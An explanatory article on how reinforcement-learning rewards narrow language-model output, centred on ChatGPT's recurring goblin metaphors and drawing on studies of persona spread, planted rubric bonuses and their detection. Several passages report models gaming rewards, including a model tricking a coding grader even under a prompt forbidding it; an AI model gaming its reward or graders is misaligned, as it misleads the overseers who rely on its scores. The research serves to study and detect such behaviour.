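A reward can narrow the output even if it takes some account of the prompt. Suppose a scorer gives weddings 4 points more than anything else but deducts 3 points if a wedding does not suit the opening. An unsuitable wedding still scores 1 point more than the alternatives. If the reference model writes about weddings 0.1% of the time, they make up more than half of the stories once β falls to about 0.14. If the scorer deducted 5 points instead, unsuitable weddings would be rarer than in the reference model, and lowering β would make them rarer still.

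Typicality bias would even reduce the share of weddings, because it favours text that is typical for the prompt. In the earlier example, weddings had a 0.1% share in the reference model and a lead of 4 points, which gave them a 74.9% share at β = 0.5. If each topic is treated as a single text and α is also 0.5, that share falls to 0.3%.

A reward that is accurate on the training prompts may still not prevent over-focus on other prompts, because it never scores the answers to them. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on one side's answers to questions from areas such as education and lifestyle. The model then took the same side on 99% of questions about work and 99% of questions about family, although training had included neither area. That training used no reward, and it spread a value rather than a topic, but the result shows that a preference learned on some prompts can become the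 default on others.

Motifs are a more direct exception, because they do not have to replace the subject of the prompt. Suppose one playful comparison with an animal makes almost any answer slightly better. A reward that depends closely on the prompt and scores every answer accurately will still favour including the comparison each time. A reader may be tired of it by the twentieth answer, but a reward that scores answers one at a time cannot account for this.

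## How a reward for a nerdy style spread goblins through ChatGPT

ChatGPT developed a similar habit in 2025 and 2026. Its answers usually stayed on the subject, but they kept comparing things to goblins. One user posted *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, after seeing the word three times in four messages. One message included the warning "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast", and another called its main point "the important goblin". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) gave more examples, including an answer that called ovens "filthy little goblins".

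### The first counts

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

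A 175% rise means the word became 2.75 times as common, but it may still have been rare. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before, fewer than three in 10,000 would have afterwards. OpenAI did not find the figures especially alarming at the time, and it acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and both users and staff noticed it. This time the company looked at where the goblins appeared and found them concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Each personality added its own system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The Nerdy prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who should puncture pretension with playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world.

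The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses (66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7, compared with 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34). These figures count mentions, so a response that uses the word three times counts three times.

OpenAI also compared how often GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins under each personality:

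| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | GPT-5.4's rate as a multiple of GPT-5.2's |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient | fell | below 1 |
| Professional | fell | below 1 |

OpenAI reasoned that if the models had merely picked up an internet trend, the goblins would have been spread more evenly. This argument is not conclusive on its own, because a prompt that asks for nerdy, playful language could bring out a trend that doesn't appear in businesslike answers. OpenAI says the prompt explains part of the quirk, but a prompt that stays the same cannot easily explain a fortyfold rise between two models. The company suspected that something in the personality training was strengthening the habit.

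### The audit of the reward

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared how its reward signals scored attempts that mentioned a goblin or a gremlin and attempts at the same task that did not. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the attempts with creature words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

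Comparing attempts at the same task is a good way to isolate the effect of mentioning goblins on the score. If goblins had turned up more often in easy tasks, where every attempt scored well, a comparison across tasks could have made them seem to raise the score even if they didn't.

The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it does not measure how large the advantage was. The word itself may not have raised the scores, because answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. Researchers could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word such as "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again.

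The distinction may hardly affect the model's habits at first, since training makes everything in a well-scored answer more probable, including words that contributed nothing to the score. It matters more for the remedy, because if the reward was for whimsical comparisons, a model that no longer mentioned goblins could score just as well with other creatures. OpenAI later found that the model's tic words also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most of its uses of "frog" were legitimate.

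The source of the scores is also unclear. Mother Jones attributes them to human evaluators, while OpenAI mentions only a reward signal and does not say whether it came from people, a model trained on their choices, or a model following written criteria.

### From the Nerdy prompt to other answers

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the audit did not explain why goblins also appeared without it. The company therefore tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures as training progressed, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from answers given with the prompt to those given without it.

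Goblin mentions can grow by the same factor in both conditions and still be much more common in one than in the other. Suppose 1% of answers with the prompt and 0.01% of answers without it mention a goblin, and training quadruples both rates, to 4% and 0.04%. A user who chose Nerdy would then see goblins regularly, while most other users would hardly ever see one.

The figures for the released models do not fit this pattern well. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions became 39.8 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common under Default, so the ratio between the two rates grew by a factor of about 24. If training had raised both rates in proportion, that ratio would not have changed. OpenAI's post does not reconcile the two findings. One comes from a comparison within a training run and the other from a comparison between finished products, and other changes between the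 two models may have reduced goblin mentions under some personalities. The fall under Efficient and Professional suggests this. Still, the claim of nearly equal growth describes training and is a poor guide to what users saw.

Goblins also spread to the other answers through the training data. Developers often train a model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. An earlier model may have written some of these examples during reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contain a goblin. The model then writes more answers with goblins, some of these become examples for fine-tuning, and the model trained on them is even more likely to use the word.

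The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how a small preference could build up in this way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0.1% of the reference model's answers mention a goblin and that the reward advantage of a goblin equals β. Training then multiplies the odds of a goblin by e, or about 2.7, which raises the rate to 0.27%. If the next model is trained to imitate those answers before its own reward training begins, it starts at 0.27% and ends at 0.73%. The model after that reaches 2%. The KL penalty does not stop the increase, because each round compares the policy with a new reference model whose goblin rate already includes the earlier increases. OpenAI has not said how strong a penalty it used or how much of its fine-tuning data came from earlier models.

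When OpenAI searched the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search doesn't show how much these examples contributed to the habit. OpenAI says only that later training "can spread or reinforce" a tic, especially if developers reuse the model's answers.

### The remedies and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. Based on the shares above, this alone should have removed about two thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions, and OpenAI's count for GPT-5.4 did drop. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them.

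These last two changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. ChatGPT never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins increased again compared with GPT-5.4. This is probably the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It does not show which of the two routes caused the increase, because GPT-5.5 may have trained with the faulty reward as well as on the contaminated examples. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train a version of the model with only the reward or only the examples, which is very expensive for a model of that size.

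Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. Because retraining would not have been quick, OpenAI added a line to the instructions that Codex gives the model, telling it never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless the user's request clearly made them relevant. The line became public when the company put the instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It appeared there twice, as Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* notes. According to Mother Jones, Wired was the first to report it, on 28 April 2026, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

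An instruction like this discourages the habit but doesn't remove it from the model. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for users who wanted to "let the creatures run free".

It is not publicly known whether the deeper remedies worked. Their effects should first have appeared in models that began training after March 2026, but no goblin counts are known to have been published for any model later than GPT-5.5. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed what research papers, developers and users had reported about such habits up to 1 October 2026. The review covers two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and includes complaints about Astra's dense prose and repeated explanations, but it gives no figures for goblins. Wu, Li and colleagues found that comparable measurements of the newest models are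 scarce in general. Without them, a lack of complaints about goblins would be weak evidence that the goblins are gone.

### What outsiders could check

Some evidence for the rise comes from outside the company. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Arena plotted how often successive GPT models used words such as "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll", and said that its data confirmed the rise. It did not instruct the models to avoid mentioning creatures, so its users saw GPT-5.5 without the Codex rule.

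The post's author then spent about an hour trying to get five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, to mention goblins, collecting ten answers to each question. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 never said "goblin" when asked for a creature beginning with G or for its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". GPT-5.2 said it in five of ten answers to the first question and eight of ten to the second. When asked an open question about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the three later models never did. The author took these results as evidence against the idea that RLHF had caused the goblins, and leaned towards explaining them by a weak tendency that coding personas sometimes bring out.

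OpenAI's explanation is compatible with these results, because a model can overuse goblin metaphors in playful answers without naming goblins as its favourite creature. Ten answers are also far too few to detect an uncommon motif. If 1% of answers mention a goblin, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time.

The same post includes guesses people made before OpenAI published its findings. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that a model trying hard to write well, without understanding good writing, might become fixated on one or two tricks. He suggested that a couple of human raters might have liked goblin imagery, and that some quirk of training then gave their approval too much weight. This is close to OpenAI's account, except that OpenAI traces the preference to the reward for one personality and does not mention raters. Others pointed to programmers' long-standing habit of blaming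 mysterious faults on gremlins and gnomes. That slang may explain why the models produced such metaphors at all, which they had to do before a reward could reinforce them, but it does not explain why the metaphors became so much more common from one model to the next.

None of this tests the central claim that a reward for nerdiness caused the rise. As far as is known, nobody outside OpenAI has examined the reward signal or repeated the audit, and the figures are the company's own. There is some reason to believe them, since OpenAI was reporting a harmless mistake of its own. But its explanation may leave out contributing causes that OpenAI did not look for.

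### Goblins under different system prompts

Outsiders have been able to study the second half of the account, the spread from one system prompt to others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* why a behaviour learned under one prompt sometimes appears only under that prompt and sometimes under every prompt. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no instructions, which also influences its answers when it plays other roles. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default would change this shared persona and so spread the behaviour, while training under a prompt for a very different role would mostly change that role.

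To make training data, the researchers had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, answer varied user requests under a system prompt that combined the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt with an instruction to include a goblin in every answer. One answer, to a question about the time in Perth, mentioned the ancient wisdom of the goblins. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on these answers, replacing the original system prompt with one of 15 others, which included a plain "You are a helpful assistant", a merchant, an angel and a string of nonsense. They did the same with three other behaviours: agreeing with a user's wrong solution, reasoning briefly, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. This produced 120 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model, behaviour and replacement prompt.

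For each of them, the team measured how narrowly the behaviour was confined to its training prompt. For goblins, this narrowness is the percentage of answers that mention a goblin under the training prompt, minus the average percentage under the other prompts. If a model mentions goblins in 60% of answers under the merchant prompt and an average of 10% under the others, its narrowness is 50 points.

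The researchers also measured how far each prompt was from the default persona. Before any fine-tuning, they ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt, averaged the activations, and compared each average with the average for no system prompt. Behaviours learned under more distant prompts stayed narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

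These correlations are fairly strong, but their strength varied between behaviours, and there were only 15 training prompts per behaviour for each model. Zhao and colleagues say the distance can help predict which of several prompts will lead to wider spread, but not how far a given behaviour will spread.

After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%. By contrast, training under the nerdy sentence alone produced goblins mostly under that sentence, with a narrowness of 61.9 points.

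This is awkward for the simplest version of OpenAI's story, in which a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt leaks into everything else. A second experiment suggests how it could have leaked after all. The team first trained a model on goblin answers without any system prompt, and then trained it on goblin answers again under another prompt. The percentages of answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three choices of the later prompt, were as follows:

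| Training on goblin answers | Under the later prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Only under the later prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First without a system prompt, then under the later prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only under the later prompt had almost no effect under other prompts. After the model had learned the habit in its default state, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Something like that earlier stage may have happened at OpenAI if examples with goblins entered the general fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt. In that case, the reused examples did more than amplify the habit, because they could have made it possible for later Nerdy training to affect ordinary answers. This is a conjecture, since OpenAI has not said which prompts accompanied the examples.

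The effect also appeared when the two training stages taught different behaviours. When goblin training without a system prompt came first, the narrowness of a later habit, agreeing with wrong solutions, fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. The first stage also moved the later prompts closer to the default persona, as the team's hypothesis predicts.

To test the hypothesis more directly, Zhao and colleagues used web texts unrelated to goblins to train a model to answer under the nerdy sentence as it would with no system prompt. This removed nearly all of the distance between the nerdy and default personas. When they then taught the model to cheat on coding tests under the nerdy sentence, the narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero. For goblin mentions, the narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. Closeness to the default persona affects how far a behaviour spreads, but goblin mentions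 remained mostly tied to the nerdy sentence.

They also tested which positions in a text carry the habit. In a fine-tuned model, they replaced the activations at certain positions with those from the model before fine-tuning. When the habit had stayed narrow, doing this at the system prompt removed many of the goblins. Replacing the activations at the short marker before every answer worked better when the habit had spread widely. This fits the idea of a shared persona, since the marker is the same in every context.

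The study has limits as a test of what happened in ChatGPT. Its models are far smaller than OpenAI's, and they learned about goblins from examples in which every answer contained one. No reward was involved, so the results say nothing about whether the Nerdy reward favoured goblins, only about how a habit might spread once a model has it. Learning from a reward may also spread a habit differently. In a separate experiment, the same researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose grader could be tricked. Under the training prompt, which described an expert programmer, the model tricked the grader in 49.8% of answers. Under three other prompts it did so in 41.8% to 54.7%, and one of those prompts expressly forbade it. A rewarded behaviour can therefore spread almost completely, although an expert programmer is presumably much closer to the default assistant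 than a playful mentor is. (The team's remedy, a penalty on changes to the default persona, reduced the spread of both goblins and cheating.)

### Goblins and weddings

The weddings took over whole plots, whereas a goblin fills only a few words in an answer about something else. In the invented example used earlier, a policy that always writes about weddings has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from its reference model. If a policy raises the share of answers with a goblin from 0.1% to 1% and changes nothing else, its divergence is about 0.014 nats. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent the weddings could therefore leave the goblins almost untouched. A scorer that gave more weight to the prompt could also have little effect on them, because they appeared in otherwise relevant answers.

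Every story that OpenAI's staff tried reportedly ended at a wedding, while most of ChatGPT's answers presumably never mentioned a goblin. A tester who read a hundred answers might have found no goblins, or one that seemed charming. But ChatGPT is so widely used that the same low rate produces many goblins, and daily users will notice the repetition.

The goblins under the Nerdy prompt arguably count as over-focus. The prompt called for playful and strange language, but not for the same creature again and again, and OpenAI's audit found a reward that favoured the creature. The goblins in answers outside Nerdy are a clearer case, because those users had not asked for nerdy whimsy and the reward did not apply to their answers. The wedding model's weddings did not have to transfer from one kind of prompt to another in the same way, because the sentiment reward applied to every story the model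 wrote in training.

The goblin case is also far better documented. The wedding story rests on one person's recollection, whereas OpenAI published dated counts, a comparison of rewards within tasks, and measurements with and without the prompt. The evidence is weakest on the spread from the Nerdy condition to everyone else's answers. OpenAI's training measurements and product figures point to different amounts of spread, and the nearest outside experiment found little spread from the nerdy prompt alone.

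## Other rewards that narrowed a model's output

OpenAI had seen a reward narrow a model's writing years before the goblins. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained "smart copiers" that took whole sentences from news articles and, less often (71% of the time), from Reddit posts. Nothing in the network's design encouraged copying. The models learned which sentences to take and tended to skip irrelevant opening text. But labellers did not prefer the results to the first three sentences of the source, which a program can copy without training.

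The researchers suspected that labellers were rewarding the wrong thing, and the agreement rates support this. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the labellers 46% of the time.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore changed how OpenAI worked with labellers. The researchers gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and commented regularly on their work. When choosing between two summaries, labellers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The team called the 2019 model "highly extractive" and checked that its own models did not merely learn to copy. It is unclear which change reduced the copying, because the team also used larger models and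 trained only on Reddit posts, where simple copying works badly.

In the same project, the team overoptimised a summariser against a learned reward, and its summaries followed a single misspelt template. The reward is very likely the cause, since policies optimised less strongly wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. Stiennon and colleagues had included a KL penalty partly to stop the policy from collapsing to a single mode, and the template roughly fits that description.

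### Stock jokes

In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT. More than 90% were repeats of the same 25 jokes.

Human feedback may have contributed, since familiar jokes may be the safest choice when raters judge one joke at a time. But old jokes are also common in the text that language models learn from. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the count on the model from before its reward training, so the role of the reward is only an inference. Models newer than that version of ChatGPT still give stock answers, as the 2026 experiment with metaphors about time shows.

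### Book reviews that praise everything

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared models before and after reward training. They define "generative monoculture" as output less varied than the human writing a model learned from. They took 742 books from the review site Goodreads, with ten human reviews of each, and had several models write up to ten reviews per book. A sentiment classifier then marked each review as positive or negative.

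| Who wrote the reviews | Books with average sentiment above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama-2, before any chat training | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, which is Llama-2 trained on example conversations | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, which had RLHF | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

Each review counts as 0 or 1, so an average above 0.95 over ten reviews means all ten were positive. GPT-4 therefore praised every book every time, including those readers had disliked.

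Wu and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that RLHF reduces variety the most. The share rises by 39 points between Llama-2 and Vicuna, which had no reward training, and by 37 points between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. The two chat models also came from different developers and were trained on different data, so the reward may not account for all of the second increase. The researchers did not train one model with and without RLHF while keeping everything else the same.

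Asking the models to write as a particular person helped a little. The share fell from 82.1% to 58.1% for Llama-2-chat but stayed above 97% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem either, because at 1.5, with no limit on unlikely tokens, only about half of Llama-2-chat's reviews were still coherent.

Wu and colleagues also sorted the reviews into about 2,000 topics and found that a group with keywords such as "rob" and "kill" had become much rarer than in the human reviews. They think RLHF is the likely cause. If so, unlike in the wedding example, training would have suppressed a subject without putting a favourite in its place.

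They also found that less variety can be welcome when models solve programming problems. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet used a smaller range of algorithms than human programmers, but the models' solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct.

### A planted preference for one word

A real reward combines many preferences, so it is hard to show that any one of them produced a habit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a preference themselves. They studied training in which a language model scores answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

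Their set-up used two judges. One scored each answer normally, from 0 to 1. The other looked only for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it found it. The policy, a small model called Qwen3-4B, trained on the total. The researchers could then track the normal score, which they call the clean reward, separately from the proxy reward that training was raising.

They planted four kinds of preference: for certain words, for a warm or polite tone, for answers that praise themselves, and for a fixed three-part format. They tried each preference on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, for a total of eight runs. For the word preference, the reward favored "empower" on the first task and "feel free" on the second. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to earn the bonus, and the proxy reward kept rising while the clean reward stalled or fell.

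| Task | Rewarded feature | Training step when it took hold | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Polite tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | "Feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | "Empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

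Wang and colleagues dated the start of a habit by requiring two conditions at once. The average gap between the proxy and clean rewards had to reach about 0.1, meaning that roughly a fifth of all answers received the bonus. The feature also had to appear in a minimum share, set between 15% and 30%, of the answers with nearly perfect proxy scores. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often. Neither condition requires the clean reward to fall, so the dates mark when a habit spread, not when quality began to suffer.

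The odds ratio compares how often good and poor answers contained the feature during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Self-praise was much more common in poor answers, so the clean part of the reward initially discouraged it. "Empower" was slightly more common in good answers and could spread along with them, much as mentions of goblins could be reinforced when they appeared in answers that scored well for playfulness.

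Wang and colleagues conclude that features associated with good answers take hold sooner, even when the bonus changes. The six runs fit that order within each task, but the extra runs are less convincing. With a bonus of 0.3, the three-part format had a higher odds ratio than "feel free" (0.88 compared with 0.79), yet it took hold at step 316 and "feel free" at step 133. The order was also reversed with a bonus of 1.0. This may be because the two features belonged to different tasks, but if so, the odds ratio alone is a poor guide to timing.

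Once a habit had started, it usually spread fast. "Feel free" went from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps. The three-part format was slower, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% whatever the size of the bonus, probably because it is harder for a small model to produce than a set word or phrase. When the team asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, the model included the requested words every time but produced the format in only 66% of attempts.

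#### Two preferences that the policy never exploited

In the other two runs, which rewarded a polite tone in instruction-following and a fixed format in health answers, the policy did not learn to collect the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy produced these features too rarely in those settings to receive the bonus often. They did not test this by training for longer. If they are right, knowing that a reward is biased is not enough to predict whether a policy will learn to exploit the bias. On health questions, the policy learned to collect the same bonus for a polite tone within 68 steps.

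#### What the habits cost

On HealthBench, a test of health answers, training with the clean reward raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for "feel free", the score rose only to 44.4, and with the bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1, well below the starting score. On a test of following instructions, the "empower" run ended at 27.3, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after clean training. These comparisons are the strongest evidence in the study that the planted reward caused the lower scores, because the clean runs used the same model and task without the bonus.

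The bonus was half the scale, though, which is probably much cruder than a real judge's preference. Reducing it to 0.3 delayed "feel free" by 42 steps but did not prevent it. The clean reward is also only a score from another model. Two of the researchers checked it by scoring answers from 24 evaluation steps themselves, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

### Finding a habit in the training log

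The team knew roughly when each habit began, so it could test whether a detector would find the habit without being told what to look for. The detector is a language model with tools for reading and analysing a training log. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean reward or the bonus. It compares answers from early and late in training, identifies a feature that may have changed, and counts that feature at steps in between to locate when it began to spread. Comparing over time is essential because a single health answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal.

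Across the six runs, the best version's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps, including 82 for the gradual change in the format run. The same underlying model was off by 198 steps as a general coding agent without the special procedure. A simpler monitor, which judged three examples at each of 16 steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

The detector was better at identifying when a habit began than what the habit was. It correctly identified "empower", but in the "feel free" run it cited the phrase as evidence and then described the problem as growing length. In the run with the polite tone, it reported padding with commentary rather than the tone. The evaluation included only runs in which a habit had taken hold, so it does not show how often the detector would wrongly flag a run without one.

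### Narrowing that nobody planted

A rubric can narrow a model's output even without a deliberate bonus. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction with a fixed rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against the untrained model's stories soon levelled off at 55% to 65%. The team reports an entropy ratio of 0.73 for the trained model's output, compared with 0.93 for a method that adds criteria gradually and compares stories in pairs. The fixed rubric evidently reduced variety, but entropy doesn't measure whether the stories had begun to share a subject. Counting topics would make this a much closer test of the wedding story.

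While studying how to train models not to deceive, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all replies from their smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, opened with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose" (*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*). GPT-4o found the pattern when the team asked it to look for repeated openings and other signs of a model exploiting its reward. The larger Llama models had milder habits, such as opening with "Certainly".

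The team suggests that the phrase was a stylistic shortcut that earned a high reward whatever the reply contained. The evidence for this is weak. The model could also have learned the phrase from the example replies it was trained on before reward training. Reward training held the KL divergence near 0.15. If that figure is the total for a whole reply, in nats, and 95% of replies opened with "Unfortunately" afterwards, then about three quarters must have done so before. If it is an average per token, the reward could have introduced the phrase even if the model almost never used it before. Counting the openings before and after reward training would show which happened.

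The clearest case of a reward removing part of a model's output comes from mathematics. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a model on one example that gave a high reward to bare final answers. The average response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 in 58 steps, with most of the drop in the first 20, and the model largely stopped writing out its reasoning. Its accuracy on several tests fell only after its responses had shortened, so a word count would have given early warning.

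#### The same letter for different questions

A reward can lead a model to favour one output even when the reward itself does not favour that output. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small Qwen model answered 64 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options, by giving a single letter. At each step the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions and rewarded the model when its answers to a question agreed, whether or not they were correct.

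The easiest way for a model to agree with itself is to give the same letter every time. The model could have earned the same reward by answering B to one question and G to the next, but it mostly settled on one letter for all of them. The researchers point out that the questions shared the same trained parameters, which probably explains this.

The reward's role in this is fairly clear. In four separate runs, the researchers gradually strengthened a bonus for exploration, and the model left its collapsed state near 0.2431, the threshold their theory predicted. Christiano's explanation of the weddings assumes that the scorer preferred weddings to every other subject, but the letter experiment suggests that such a preference is not always necessary. If several subjects score equally well and the reward does not depend on the prompt, chance and shared parameters may be enough to select one.

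### What the cases share

In most of these cases, the model found an easier substitute for the task that still scored well. Copying a sentence is easier than summarising an article, and adding "empower" is easier than giving better advice. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute this to compression. A reward reduces everything people want from an answer to one number, so many different answers get the same score. Training then favours traits that still raise the number and are easy to produce. Their examples include long answers, deferential formatting and, in images, high-contrast artifacts. An image model that gave a foggy morning and a candlelit room the same hard contrast would have narrowed its output much as a text model does when it repeats a stock phrase.

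An output can be easy to produce and well rewarded without being over-focused. The copied summaries kept to the subject of their sources, so the prompt still determined what they were about. ChatGPT's stock jokes all answered requests for a joke. The glowing book reviews repeated an attitude, as a model that flatters every user does, and the short answers in mathematics shared only their brevity. "Unfortunately" is closer to over-focus, since a recurring phrase can be a motif. But the prompts in that study typically gave the model sensitive information that it could disclose or hide, and "Unfortunately, I must inform you" is a reasonable way to begin such a disclosure. The cause is also uncertain, so this is only a possible case of over-focus.

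The overoptimised summaries meet the full definition because stronger optimisation of the reward produced the same misspelt template for posts on different matters, which did not call for it. The "empower" run also meets it, and the researchers know the cause because they introduced it themselves. "Feel free" qualifies too, although a reader might never object to such an ordinary way to end a health answer. The repeated letter also qualifies because the questions called for a letter, but not for the same one.

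All of these cases come from experiments, and in each the habit appeared on the kind of prompt used in training. Wang, Hao and their co-authors also tested their models on other tasks, including general writing, but for those they report only scores, not how often the models wrote "empower".

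## How over-focus is detected and prevented

A developer can check whether a model's habit of writing "empower" has spread by counting how often it uses the word in answers to unrelated prompts. A developer who doesn't yet know which word to count can run the same check on every word and topic at once.

### A test across prompts

The developer first collects several hundred unrelated prompts, such as story openings, recipes and tax questions. Some should be of types not used in reward training, because narrowing on some prompts can spread to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that after reward training made a model's answers less varied on questions it could solve, its answers to unsolved questions became less varied too.

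The reference model and the trained model then answer every prompt several times with the same sampling settings. A person or another language model sorts the texts by topic without knowing which model wrote them. To find motifs, a program counts every word and short phrase and lists those that are much more common in the trained model's texts. Among thousands of words, some will be more common by chance, so the developer checks whether those at the top of the list are also more common on a second set of prompts.

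Suppose a developer collects five answers to each of 400 prompts from each model, and "lighthouse" comes top of the list. The counts (all invented) are:

| Prompts | Answers with a lighthouse, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sea stories | 40 of 500 | 60 of 500 |
| 100 crime stories | 2 of 500 | 45 of 500 |
| 100 recipes | 0 of 500 | 12 of 500 |
| 100 tax questions | 1 of 500 | 13 of 500 |

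Sea stories often call for a lighthouse, so the developer sets them aside. Among the other answers, the share with a lighthouse rose from 3 in 1,500 (0.2%) to 70 in 1,500 (4.7%). It also matters how many prompts these 70 answers came from. If they came from 14 prompts, with a lighthouse in all five answers to each, the model would have a few stock answers rather than the motif that a spread over 58 prompts would show.

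The developer next tests whether the reward favours lighthouses. They take 100 ordinary answers and write two versions of each, identical except that one compares something to a lighthouse and the other to a signpost. If the lighthouse version scores 0.32 points higher on average and β was 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of a lighthouse by exp(3.2), or about 25, which raises 0.2% to 4.7%. Such a close match to the observed rate would be strong evidence that the reward caused the habit. If the two versions scored the same, the developer would check other possible causes, such as the examples used for fine-tuning.

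Matched texts are harder to write for whole topics, because replacing a wedding with a rescue changes most of the story. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *HARVE* when they tested reward models on legal and policy questions. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite good answers to introduce one fault while keeping the length and structure, and law students supervised by attorneys reviewed the pairs. The faulty answers were on average only 1% longer. Readers could similarly check that the wedding and rescue stories were equally well written.

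Detecting a rare motif takes many samples. If 1% of answers contain a motif, 300 answers have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But a developer needs about 8,000 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% at the usual 5% significance level. The rise in "goblin" that OpenAI first measured was also about threefold, so a small test before launch could easily have missed it.

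### Why the usual scores miss it

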